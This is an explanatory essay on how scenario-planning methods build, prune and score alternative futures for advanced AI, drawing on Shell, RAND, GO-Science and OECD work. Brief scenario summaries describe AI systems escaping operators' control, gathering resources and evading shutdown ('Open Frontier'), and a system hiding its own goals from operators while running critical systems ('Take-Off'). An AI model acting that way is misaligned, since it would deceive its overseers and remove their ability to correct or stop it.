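# How scenario-planning methods score and compare alternative futures for advanced AI

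## What scenario planning is and what gets scored

Scenario planners prepare for an uncertain future by describing several possible futures and working out what each would require of them, whereas forecasters try to predict which one will happen. Analysts working for the United States Air Force developed the modern method in the 1950s. Companies and government planning offices adopted it over the next two decades, and researchers have since applied it to advanced artificial intelligence. Some planners only describe the futures, while others also ask experts to score them for likelihood and for harm or benefit, then use the scores to choose between policies.

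A government with money for only one large AI programme might have to decide whether to prepare first for one dominant AI system or for many interacting ones. It might prepare for a dominant system by hiring the technical staff and passing the laws it would need to inspect the leading AI project and, if necessary, stop it. It might prepare for trouble among many systems by requiring thousands of firms to report incidents and setting rules for how automated agents deal with one another.

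In a *single-agent future*, one highly capable AI system, or the project that controls it, has decisive influence. In a *many-systems future*, outcomes arise from many AI systems and their users interacting, with none in control. A world with thousands of AI products would still be a single-agent future if one of them had decisive influence.

A forecast alone is not enough to choose between the two programmes. Suppose forecasters give the many-systems future a probability of 70 percent. The government could still do well to prepare for the other future first, if being unprepared there would do far more harm, or if preparation would achieve little in the more likely one. The 70 percent figure reflects neither of these considerations, and it may also assume that the AI industry will keep its present shape.

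In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) based his case against single forecasts mainly on that last weakness. Pierre Wack was an economist who ran business-environment planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell from 1971 to 1981. He argued that forecasts are usually about right because the world usually changes little, but that they fail at major shifts, when managers need them most. As an example, he noted that the best-known American economic forecasters had done well for more than half of the period since 1970 but had made large errors on four occasions, each around a recession, a recovery or a jump in inflation. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that American output would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it fell by 1.8 percent. Wack chose these cases to support his argument, and a forecaster could reply that a wider range would have covered the recession.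 But those forecasters could learn from decades of earlier recessions, whereas people forecasting advanced AI have no record of earlier transitions to it.

### The terms, in one small example

Suppose the government's planners focus on how fast AI improves and whether one system or many come to shape events. Each is a *dimension*, an uncertain factor that differs between scenarios. The states a dimension can take are its *conditions*, here "fast" and "slow" for the first and "one" and "many" for the second. Two dimensions with two conditions each give four combinations. Five dimensions with three conditions each would give 243, and planners can use a technique called morphological analysis to shorten such lists.

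A *scenario* is an internally consistent description of one possible future, which planners use to prepare for it. A scenario for "fast, one" might be that one laboratory's system speeds up its own development, rivals fall too far behind to catch up, and the laboratory dictates terms to governments. A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability or a range, such as a 70 percent chance that there will be many systems.

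Practitioners have never agreed on what a scenario is. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) traces complaints about this to a 1991 remark that few techniques in futures studies had caused so much confusion. *Scenario success criteria* (Bradfield, 2012) recounts that some writers use "scenario" to mean the state of the world at a chosen date, while others mean the chain of events that leads there. This difference affects scoring, because an expert who scores a chain is scoring every link in it. Many chains could end in a single-agent future, so any one of them is less likely than the end state. Two experts who disagree widely about "fast, one" may therefore be rating different things.

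A *likelihood rating* is an expert's score for how likely a condition or scenario is. Such scores are probabilities only if they satisfy the rules of probability. The planners' four combinations exclude one another and cover every case, so their probabilities must add up to 1, whereas four ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 need not add up to any particular total. *Plausibility* is a weaker judgement that a scenario could happen, with no estimate of how probable it is. An expert may find all four combinations plausible and think one of them ten times as probable as another. An *impact rating* is a score for how much a condition or scenario would harm or benefit society if it came about. An expert can therefore call "fast, one" improbable and still rate its impact as the worst of the four.

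### From RAND to three schools

After the Second World War, the US Department of Defense had to choose which weapons to develop long before anyone could know what the political situation would be when they were ready or what weapons rival states would build. Bradfield traces two tools, the Delphi study and scenarios, to that problem. The RAND Corporation, a research group that worked for the Air Force, developed the Delphi study to pool the judgement of many experts. It is a survey in several rounds in which experts see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Officials also needed models of future environments for testing policies, and scenarios grew out of RAND's work on those models. Herman Kahn, the leading strategist at RAND, wrote sequences of events that could end in nuclear war, including war by accident.

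Kahn attached no probabilities to his scenarios. Millett (2009) explains in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* that Kahn offered them as strictly hypothetical cases to plan with. *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, the research organisation Kahn founded in 1961, describes plausibility as a great virtue in a scenario. But it says analysts should not limit themselves to the most plausible or probable cases, because real history often looks implausible beforehand.

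Wack knew of Kahn's approach and tried it at Shell's French company. He crossed two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, to get four scenarios in the same layout as the AI example above. They were of little use because combining obvious uncertainties only gave managers obvious and conflicting strategies. Shell's planners later showed top management four scenarios for the world oil market, but those didn't help the managers decide what to do either. Wack decided that planners needed to find the parts of the future that were already fixed, which he called predetermined elements. For example, someone who sees heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges knows that something extraordinary will happen in the cities downstream, and on roughly which day. His team looked for predetermined elements in oil by studying the producing countries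 one by one. They worked out that Iran's reserves would soon be shrinking relative to its output, so Iran would want to stop expanding production and raise prices. The team found that several outcomes that had looked uncertain were impossible.

*The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) sorts the methods that developed in these years into three main schools. The *intuitive logics* school came out of Shell, the consultancy SRI International and Global Business Network, which Peter Schwartz and his associates founded in 1988. A team builds the scenarios from its own judgement, often in workshops and mostly on a two-by-two grid, and does not assign them probabilities. According to Millett, Wack's reason for this was that managers relied too heavily on financial and statistical forecasts, and a scenario with a probability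 looked like another forecast. A 2013 history of scenario planning at Shell in Harvard Business Review likewise stated that the practice had never really been about predicting the future. *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method* (Wright, Bradfield and Cairns) lists the method's aims as understanding causes, challenging conventional thinking and improving decisions. A team can pursue the first two without estimating likelihood.

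Unlike Wack, planners at General Electric under Ian Wilson assigned intuitive probabilities to four scenarios in 1971. Wilson stopped doing this only after he moved to SRI and adopted Wack's approach. The two-by-two grid has since become so common that Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) complained in *The Current state of scenario development* that most practitioners did not know it was one of more than two dozen techniques.

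The French school, *la prospective*, began in the same decade as Kahn's work. The philosopher Gaston Berger founded a research centre on the premise that people can make the future, and he wanted to give politicians a picture of a France worth building. Julien, Lamonde and Latouche (1975), in *La méthode des scénarios en prospective*, call such a scenario normative. The planner starts from a desirable future and works back to the present, whereas an exploratory scenario runs forward from the present. A normative scenario can be useful without a probability, because its readers are supposed to bring it about. Michel Godet introduced numbers to the school in the mid-1970s. He wanted methods that were both rigorous and participative, and he built computer tools for the successive stages of the work. One of them, Smic-Prob-Expert, is used to determine the probability of whole scenarios.

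The third school, which Bradfield calls *probabilistic modified trends*, starts from trends and uses numbers throughout. Its founders objected that ordinary extrapolation leaves out unprecedented events. In trend-impact analysis, which dates from the early 1970s, an analyst extends a historical series into the future, lists unprecedented events that could change its course, and asks experts how probable each event is by a given date and how large its effect would be. Suppose the computing power available for training AI is projected to reach 100 units in 2030, and experts give a probability of 0.2 to a trade embargo that would cut it by 40 units. The adjusted expectation is 100 − 0.2 × 40 = 92, and the curves with and without the embargo can each serve as the basis for a scenario. Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised at RAND in 1966, adds judgements of how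 much one event changes the probability of another.

Millett, who ran such studies at the research institute Battelle, also argues that having to state probabilities makes planning teams face the likely scenarios instead of drifting towards those they find interesting or pleasant. He bases this on more than 100 of his own projects, not on a comparison of teams that used probabilities with teams that did not. Ramírez and Selin (2014) argue in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* that planners should combine the two standards instead of choosing between them.

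### Ways of exploring AI futures

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys the tools available for thinking about the future of AI, including novels and films, books by specialists, expert surveys, public polls, interdisciplinary studies, syntheses of evidence, extrapolation of data, workshops, video games and role-play. Avin judges that none of them can reliably predict where AI will go. They can widen the range of futures that people consider and give people a common language for arguing about which futures to avoid. Widening the range is useful because attention concentrates on the utopian and dystopian extremes.

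Fiction, surveys and interdisciplinary groups each contribute something different to a scored comparison. Fiction supplies many scenarios, but its writers have to entertain and are under pressure to give AI a body. Avin points out that robots and androids draw attention away from forms of intelligence that are harder to picture, such as networks and swarms. If so, fiction probably makes the single-agent future easier to imagine than the many-systems one, which may influence what experts find plausible. Surveys supply experts' ratings but not their reasons, and every estimate in a survey could be wrong in the same way. Interdisciplinary groups can supply the reasons, but they risk groupthink, and their results depend on who takes part.

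Avin also gives a rough verbal estimate of how much of each kind of work exists: too much fiction, few role-plays, and no participatory workshops on long-term AI. Most of the works the chapter cites date from 2018 or earlier, so these estimates are a poor guide to the present. Avin's call for realistic role-plays led to one, *Intelligence Rising*.

### Four things an expert can score

A score from any of these exercises can measure one of four things. The examples on the right are invented.

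| What the expert scores | The question | An answer in the AI example |
|---|---|---|
| The importance of a dimension | How much does the outcome depend on which condition holds? | The pace of AI improvement matters a great deal |
| A condition | How likely, or how harmful, is this state? | "Fast" has a probability of 0.6 |
| A whole scenario | How likely, or how harmful, is this combination? | "Fast, one" has a probability of 0.3 |
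| A policy within a scenario | How well would this policy do if the scenario came about? | Powers of inspection earn 80 points out of 100 in "fast, one" |

An expert can call the pace of improvement very important without expecting it to be fast or considering it uncertain. By Wack's reasoning, a factor that matters greatly but is already fixed belongs in the background of every scenario and should not be a dimension.

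Scoring a whole scenario takes more than averaging the ratings of its conditions. Suppose "fast" has a probability of 0.6 and "one" has a probability of 0.5. If the two conditions are independent, "fast, one" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If they are linked, its probability can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. It cannot exceed 0.5 because every "fast, one" future is also a "one" future, and it cannot be below 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.1 because the probability that at least one condition holds cannot exceed 1. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.55, which is higher than the combination's maximum. For impact, the separate ratings don't even set bounds on the combination. A dominant system might be tolerable if it emerged over decades and catastrophic if it emerged in a week, in which case adding separate ratings for "fast" and "one" would not give the harm of the two together.

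Scoring a policy requires a further step, for which Wright, Cairns and Goodwin, in *Teaching scenario planning*, propose multi-attribute decision analysis. In its usual form, the planners list their objectives, score each policy on each objective as things would stand in a given scenario, multiply each score by the weight of its objective, and add up:

V(a, s) = w₁v₁(a, s) + w₂v₂(a, s) + … + wₙvₙ(a, s)

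Here *a* is the policy, *s* the scenario, *v* the score on one objective and *w* that objective's weight. The total depends on both the policy and the scenario, so the scenario's impact rating cannot replace it. "Fast, one" may have the worst impact rating of the four, yet every affordable policy may earn nearly the same total there because events move too quickly for inspectors to stop anything. A government that spent its one programme on that scenario because of the impact rating alone would gain very little, and might have prevented more harm in a milder scenario where its choice still made a difference.

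## Choosing the uncertainties and cutting down the combinations

Before experts can score a scenario, planners have to choose its dimensions. They start with a long list of factors that might shape the outcome and rate each one for importance and uncertainty. Factors that rate high on both become dimensions. For the government choosing between its two AI programmes, the ranking might look like this, with invented scores from 1 to 5.

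| Factor | Importance | Uncertainty | What the planners do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast AI improves | 5 | 5 | Make it a dimension |
| Whether one system or many shape events | 5 | 4 | Make it a dimension |
| The spread of AI into online services | 4 | 1 | Put it in the background of every scenario |
| Which chatbot is most popular | 1 | 5 | Drop it |

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) chose its uncertainties in 2023 for a set of AI futures that officials could test policies against. According to *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), desk research and workshops produced 27 uncertain factors, which the team grouped into five "critical uncertainties": what AI systems can do, who owns and can access them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and how far countries cooperate. The team treated four trends that were more certain as background, as Wack did with his predetermined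 elements. It expected frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day) to keep improving for some years, and a few companies to stay at or near the frontier. It also expected AI to worsen existing harms such as disinformation, and machine learning to spread further through online services.

Grouping 27 factors into five dimensions excludes some possible futures. GO-Science put small start-ups, lower computing requirements and a plentiful supply of chips and data together at the "open access" end of the ownership dimension, which leaves out a future with many start-ups and scarce chips. It also combined limited use of AI with negative public feeling about it at the "lower use" end of another dimension, which leaves out a future where the public dislikes AI but uses it heavily.

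The ranking also depends on who is using the scenarios. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the successor to the first set, describes how the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the framework for its planning. The department assumed high AI capability throughout because it wanted to know how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI. That let it focus on three of the five scenarios, but its conclusions may not hold if progress slows.

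### The four-box matrix

If planners keep only the top two factors and give each two conditions, they get the four-box matrix that Wack tried at Shell's French company. Tom Ritchey of the Swedish Morphological Society, who works on larger morphological models, points out in *General Morphological Analysis* (2022) that two-way tables like this one are small models of the same kind.

A matrix is quick to draw and easy to remember, but it leaves out every factor that ranked third or lower. If the third factor was whether AI systems do what their operators intend, the "fast, one" box would cover both a world in which the dominant system obeys its operators and one in which it deceives them. Inspectors would face very different work in those two worlds. The scenario's writer has to pick one, and readers may never notice the choice. If there are five two-ended dimensions and the matrix uses two,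 each box contains eight combinations of the other three.

The matrix leaves out middle conditions, such as a moderate pace of improvement. The team must also write a story for each of the four boxes, even if the two conditions in one of them can't both occur.

### Morphological analysis, step by step

Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist, devised morphological analysis at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. Álvarez and Ritchey (2015), in *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*, trace its later uses in fields from engineering design to policy analysis and creative writing. Once the planners have listed their dimensions and conditions, they count the combinations by multiplying:

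combinations = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

Here *n* is the number of dimensions and each *v* is the number of conditions in one of them. Seven dimensions with six conditions each give 6⁷ = 279,936 combinations. Even with two conditions each, the 14 dimensions in one expert survey on high-level AI would give 16,384, which is too many for workshop participants to read through.

The cross-consistency assessment avoids this by comparing conditions two at a time. If two conditions cannot coexist, every combination that contains both of them goes. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, shows why this saves so much work. To count the pairs, the planners multiply the numbers of conditions for every two dimensions and add up the results:

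pairs = v₁v₂ + v₁v₃ + … + vₙ₋₁vₙ

The number of pairwise judgements grows roughly with the square of the number of dimensions, whereas the number of combinations grows exponentially. A field of seven dimensions with six conditions each has 279,936 combinations but requires only 756 judgements, because there are 21 pairs of dimensions and 36 pairs of conditions for each. Judging one pair of conditions incompatible removes 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations.

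Ritchey's worked example concerns how well Swedish rescue services had prepared for accidents with hazardous materials. It has five dimensions, including planning, training and equipment, with 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4 conditions. That makes 768 combinations but only 144 pairs of conditions. For each pair of dimensions, the group first asks whether they constrain each other directly. If they do, it marks each pair of their conditions as a good fit, possible but doubtful, or impossible. The group decided, for instance, that a full preparedness plan was incompatible with basic training only. It did not have to decide whether poor training causes poor planning or the other way round, because the check covers only whether two conditions can coexist.

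The question about direct constraints helps avoid removing too many combinations. Suppose a team building AI scenarios believes that fast progress requires enormous computing power and only a few developers can get it. If computing power is already a dimension, the team can rule out "fast progress" with "little computing power", and "little computing power per developer" will limit the remaining combinations. If the team also ruled out "fast progress" with "many developers", it would impose the same constraint twice and could lose the futures in which there is enough computing power for all of them.

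Groups often find during the check that they disagree about what a condition means, so Ritchey treats a first attempt as part of designing the dimensions. The group can merge two neighbouring conditions, such as "large" and "very large", if they get the same marks throughout, and should split any condition that gets contradictory marks depending on how people read it.

Checking conditions in pairs can miss a conflict among three conditions when every two of them are compatible. For example, a country might have enough chips for any two of rapid AI research, universal public access and heavy military use, but not for all three. A pairwise check would not rule out that combination, so someone still has to review each remaining combination as a whole.

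### Impossible or merely unlikely

Ritchey allows an assessor to exclude a pair on logical, empirical or normative grounds. In a Swedish study of bomb shelters, building shelters "only" in the largest cities logically contradicted giving everyone in the country the same quality of shelter. In a study of disaster planning in Kobe, the group ruled out preventing earthquakes on empirical grounds, because no known technology can do it. The fire chiefs in the rescue study made a normative exclusion when they ruled out specialised equipment without matching training, which was possible but bad policy. Planners can use normative exclusions to design a policy, but not to show that a future is impossible.

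Logical contradictions usually account for only a small portion of the exclusions, according to Ritchey. When planners describe futures, most exclusions therefore rest on experience of how the world works, which makes it harder to separate the impossible from the unlikely. Ritchey's 2015 paper has a separate mark for pairs that are far-fetched but possible. Yet it also lets assessors exclude pairs they consider "highly improbable", and Ritchey later defined empirical constraints entirely in terms of what people judge highly improbable or implausible. Assessors therefore have to set a likelihood threshold between far-fetched and highly improbable pairs, even if they don't put a number on it.

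Removing a combination has a greater effect than giving it the lowest likelihood rating. A future that experts rate 1 out of 5 for likelihood stays on the list, where a terrible impact rating can still draw attention to it, but nobody rates the impact of a future the team has already removed. Small removals can also add up to a large loss. If a team removes 19 combinations, each with a probability of 2 percent, every removal looks harmless, but together they take away 38 percent of the probability.

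GO-Science observes that safety measures tend to lag behind capability, so faster progress may well mean less security. If an assessor therefore ruled out combining high capability with high security, no scenario would include very capable systems that are also safe. Officials would then have no scenario for studying the other problems that safe systems might cause, such as mass unemployment. GO-Science words nearly all such links as tendencies, often with a counterexample, and its first set included a scenario with 4 out of 5 for capability and 5 for safety.

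A more careful team could exclude only what is logically or physically impossible, flag the doubtful pairs and let the experts judge how likely they are, though this would leave a longer list. Ritchey says that a typical model keeps between 1 and 10 percent of its combinations, but that models of the distant future often keep many more because so little can be confidently excluded. He also insists that the group write down the reason for each verdict during the session, because people soon forget or confuse their reasons.

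### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

For each of the five uncertainties in its first set, GO-Science described two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030. For capability, the outcomes were gradual improvement under human oversight and an early form of artificial general intelligence that could improve itself and set its own goals. GO-Science conceded that using only two outcomes was unrealistic and planned to restore the detail later. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

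The team then tested each outcome against every other, which for these axes means 40 pairs, and eliminated combinations that were "particularly implausible or incoherent", leaving 13. "Incoherent" suggests a contradiction and "implausible" suggests a low likelihood, but the team does not say in the methodology chapter which description applied to each of the 19 removed combinations. Four excluded pairs could have been enough, since exactly 13 combinations remain if the high end of each axis rules out the high end of the next. The missing reasons matter because changing one of those four verdicts would change the shortlist.

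Experts voted on the 13 to help choose the final five. The team then wrote a narrative for each and replaced the extremes with scores from 1 to 5. More than 70 experts from government, industry and universities contributed at various stages. But GO-Science acknowledged that it had worked quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and might have missed evidence or perspectives.

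GO-Science produced the June 2026 edition with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has six uncertainties because the team separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use it. GO-Science describes narrowing the list from 32 to 13 to five only for the original set, and does not mention a second vote. The team rewrote the evidence and the scenarios through research, workshops and peer review. These are the scores for the new narratives.

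| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A score here shows which condition holds in a scenario, not how likely or how consequential that condition is. Adding up a row would be meaningless, because a 5 is good under security but bad for workers under labour displacement. Each scale covers the range the team considered plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

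In *Slow Burn*, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialised data run short and existing designs reach their limits. AI writes nearly all code but struggles with open-ended work. Legal and social constraints limit its use, few people lose their jobs, and defences mostly keep pace with attacks.

*Open Frontier* has the same level of capability, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have nearly caught up with the closed ones. Many companies and countries compete at the frontier. Businesses adapt the cheap models to their own needs, and so do criminals and hostile states. Occasionally an AI system escapes its operators' control, gathers resources and evades shutdown.

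In *Augmented Growth*, AI can automate most tasks that a person could do remotely. Earlier accidents have led to much better safety techniques and to shared standards among allied countries. People remain involved in most tasks, partly because computing power is scarce. Firms mostly use AI to produce more rather than to cut staff, and unemployment stays stable.

*Transformation Economy* starts from the same capability as *Augmented Growth* but ends very differently for workers. Two American companies supply the systems most users rely on. Firms automate much of their remote work from 2029, only half of the people they replace find new jobs, and most of the profits leave Britain. A four-box matrix of capability and security would place the two scenarios very close together, because they have equal scores for capability and differ by one point on security. The matrix would not show the gap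 between 5 and 1 on cooperation or between 2 and 4 on displacement.

In *Take-Off*, AI systems automate AI research, and from 2029 they outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A partnership between the US government and the leading American companies controls access to the best systems, while China races to catch up. The leading system acquired its own goals during training and hides them from its operators. They have given it control of critical systems and dismiss the warning signs because they fear losing the race.

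### What a vote for diversity selects

GO-Science's experts wanted futures that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". Voting on that basis favours unusual futures over typical ones. Suppose that nine of the 13 combinations were similar and together held 85 percent of the shortlist's total probability, while the other four were unlike any of the rest and shared the remaining 15 percent. A panel that wanted variety might well choose one of the nine and all four of the unusual ones. Four of the five chosen futures would then represent 15 percent of the probability.

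For this reason, having two slow-progress scenarios out of five does not mean that a slowdown has a 40 percent chance. GO-Science leaves likelihoods out of its scope. It also says that the scenarios overlap and that the real future will contain elements of each or move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 1. Some of its findings still imply a view of likelihood. For example, it expects control of frontier AI to remain concentrated until 2030, which suggests that *Open Frontier*, where many companies and countries compete, is less likely.

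The purpose of the exercise also influenced the selection. Because GO-Science wanted scenarios for testing British policies, it wrote them as if the UK government would not intervene. It deliberately left largely benign futures out of the first set, since most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action. This makes sense for a stress test, but counting the bad scenarios in that set would give too gloomy a picture of the future.

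Voting is also an awkward way to get diversity, because diversity is a property of the whole set of scenarios, not of any single one. If every expert picks the five most interesting futures, the winners may all be interesting for the same reason. GO-Science does not give its voting rule. A team could instead measure how far apart the scenarios are, for example by adding up the differences between their scores. On that measure, *Slow Burn* and *Take-Off* are 17 points apart out of a possible 24. *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off* are the closest pair, at 8 points, even though *Take-Off* is the only scenario in which an AI system deceives its operators while running critical systems. The sum gives a point on security the same weight as a point on adoption, so the team would still have to judge which differences matter.

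Another panel could reasonably have chosen a different five. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is open about this in its AI scenarios, which also combine morphological analysis with expert judgement. It presents its account as a record of how the team made its choices, not a method others could replicate.

### One agent or many: the missing dimension

If planners don't include "one dominant AI system or many" as a dimension, their scenarios can still mention either outcome. But each writer then decides it scenario by scenario, and nobody can compare the two futures with everything else held equal.

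Neither GO-Science set has a dimension for how many AI systems act in the world. The nearest in the 2026 edition is distribution and model access, which runs from a frontier that a few companies and countries monopolise to one where many compete and the public can afford the best systems. That dimension covers developers and countries, not AI systems. A monopolist could run millions of separate agents for its customers with none of them in control, and a single system could gain decisive influence even in a market with many developers.

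The most concentrated market and the closest approach to a single-agent future occur in different scenarios. *Transformation Economy* has the most concentrated market, with a score of 1, but its systems generally do as their operators intend, and none of them dominates. *Take-Off* scores 2 for market concentration and comes closest to a single-agent future, because its leading system resists human control and runs critical systems. Even there, GO-Science sometimes describes one leading system and sometimes several that coordinate, and China's systems are not far behind.

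*Open Frontier* comes closest to a future with many AI systems, since it has competing developers and failures that cascade from one agent to the next. But it also has the lowest capability score, while *Take-Off* has the highest. If inspection powers worked better in *Open Frontier*, an official could not tell whether the number of systems or the slower progress was the reason. Separating the two would require a scenario in which very capable AI is widely available. The first edition had one, which scored 5 for both capability and access, but no scenario in the 2026 edition scores above 3 on both.

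Planners could add "one or many" as a separate dimension, which would double the original 32 combinations to 64. GO-Science says in its glossary that axes should be independent, and this one would overlap with distribution, because a market with few developers makes a dominant system easier to imagine. Ritchey argues against throwing out overlapping dimensions at the start, since comparing them exposes conflicts between different views of a problem. In this case, the team would have to decide whether many companies competing at the frontier can go with a single dominant system. The two do not contradict each other, though they may seem an unlikely pair. If the team ruled out that combination, it would lose the future in which one of many competitors suddenly pulls ahead, and a government that had prepared only for a crowded market would have no plan for it.

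## Rating how likely a future is

Once planners have a shortlist, they have to decide how much to claim about the likelihood of each future on it. They can say only that every future is plausible, describe each one's likelihood in words, rate it on a numerical scale, or give it a probability. With each of these options, planners claim more than with the one before.

| What the planners state | Example for a single-agent future | What a reader can infer |
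|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | "This could happen by 2040" | The planners found no good reason to exclude it |
| A word from a scale | "Unlikely" | A rough range, if the planners have defined the word |
| A numerical rating | 2 out of 5 | Where that expert ranks it among the futures rated |
| A probability | 0.3 | How it compares with all the alternatives together, and how much weight to give it when choosing a policy |

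### Words, ratings and probabilities

*Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) calls a scenario plausible only if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable"; failing to find objections is not enough. The paper uses scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona as its example.

In *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Derbyshire looks for a firmer basis for plausibility in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who asked how surprised a person would be if an outcome occurred. Several incompatible outcomes can all be unsurprising, and thinking of another one doesn't change the scores of the rest. Probabilities, however, have to add up to 1, so if planners think of a new future and give it a probability of 0.1, they have to take that 0.1 from the others.

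People interpret words such as "likely" very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on that estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from a 20 percent chance of an attack to an 80 percent chance. Some organisations therefore define their words. For the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent. Readers can use such definitions to catch mistakes. For example, two mutually exclusive futures cannot both be "likely" by the IPCC's definition, because their probabilities would add up to at least 132 percent.

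Numerical ratings look more exact than words but may convey less. Suppose an expert rates the four combinations of "fast" or "slow" and "one" or "many" at 4, 3, 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings show how the expert ranks the combinations, but dividing each by their total of 10 doesn't turn them into probabilities. That calculation would give the top future 0.4. On a scale from 2 to 6, the same expert might have given 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the top future would get 5/14, or about 0.36, even though the expert's opinion was the same.

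The percentages an expert assigns to alternative futures can be inconsistent. If an expert gives four mutually exclusive futures 50, 40, 30 and 20 percent, the total is 140 percent, so the expert has made a mistake. If the futures overlapped, a total above 100 percent could be correct, but readers could not treat the figures as shares of a whole. A total below 100 percent leaves room for futures that nobody listed, and planners can make this explicit by adding "none of these" as an option.

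Once the futures exclude one another and cover every case, planners can use probabilities in ways that ratings don't allow. Millett stresses that they can revise them as evidence comes in. Suppose they start with a probability of 0.3 for a single-agent future and 0.7 for a many-systems future. Then the leading AI developer doubles its lead over its nearest rival. The planners think this had a probability of 0.6 if the world was heading for a single-agent future and 0.2 if it was not. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a single-agent future is

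(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

There is no comparable rule for revising a rating of 2 out of 5.

### The dispute over probabilities

Millett favours probabilities but also describes the objections of planners in the Shell tradition. They fear that managers will prepare only for the future with the highest number, even though an unlikely one may bring the greatest threat or opportunity. Probabilities also look more precise than they are. Teams can usually agree that a scenario is plausible but rarely agree on how probable it is, so asking for probabilities can split a group that must carry out the plan together. A colleague recalled Wack calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking", along with modelling and mechanical extrapolation.

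Shell's planners also objected on logical grounds that probabilities require a complete list of outcomes, and nobody can list outcomes that haven't been imagined. Derbyshire (2017), in *The siren call of probability*, adds that probabilities derived from observed frequencies have well-known drawbacks as a guide to the future.

Readers can still form their own probabilities when planners leave them out. Some planners in the Shell tradition tell managers to treat all the scenarios as equally likely so that they will plan for each one. Taken literally, this gives each of four scenarios a probability of 25 percent. If the team then splits "fast, one" into a version run by a company and a version run by a government, each of the five scenarios gets 20 percent. The total probability of "fast, one" rises from 25 to 40 percent, even though the team has learned nothing new.

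Climate researchers had the same argument in public. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the twenty-first century, written by a team led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic. It assigned no probabilities to them and declined to name a "best-guess" scenario. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider replied in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that society first had to assess how likely global warming was. He worried that if the experts gave no probabilities, the people using the scenarios would supply worse ones of their own. Grubler and Nakicenovic answered in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than try to guess the most likely one.

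Schneider was right that withholding probabilities has a drawback, but whether the experts' numbers would be good depends on whether they know more than the users about the particular question. A climate scientist knows far more than a minister about how the atmosphere responds to carbon dioxide, but perhaps not about which energy policies governments will choose. Similarly, an AI researcher may have an advantage in judging how fast systems will improve, but much less of one in judging whether governments will let a single company pull ahead.

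Millett's best argument is that people who assign a probability have to explain their judgements, which brings out assumptions that a story can hide. He recommends probabilities only to teams that are comfortable with them and have the resources for the analysis. Ramírez and Selin attribute part of the dispute to confusion about the words "plausibility" and "probability", though they call their findings tentative.

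Planners can meet some of the objections by asking how precise a probability has to be for the decision at hand. Suppose that preparing for a dominant AI system would prevent 80 units of harm in a single-agent future and none otherwise, while preparing for many systems would prevent 30 units in a many-systems future and none otherwise. If *p* is the probability of a single-agent future, preparing for the dominant system prevents more harm on average when

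80p > 30(1 − p), or p > 30/110 ≈ 0.27

Experts whose estimates ran from 0.35 to 0.7 would disagree widely but all support the same programme. If their estimates ran from 0.1 to 0.5, their disagreement would change the decision, and a government shown only an average of 0.3 wouldn't know this. Publishing the range addresses the complaint about false precision but not Shell's complaint about unimagined futures, because the calculation includes only the two futures on the list.

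### The OECD's four trajectories

In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes four ways that AI capabilities could develop but does not assign them probabilities.

| Trajectory | What leading AI systems can do in 2030 |
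|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly perform a range of tasks that take people hours, but with reliability problems and substantial human support |
| Progress slows | Perform well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, with people reviewing important decisions |
| Progress continues | Perform many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, with people setting the direction and limits |
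| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own, though robots still mostly lag behind people |

The authors interviewed nine technical experts, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked what level of performance each expected by 2030, what systems would still be unable to do reliably, and what evidence pointed either way. None of the eight questions they listed was about the probability of a trajectory. An OECD expert group then reviewed the draft scenarios.

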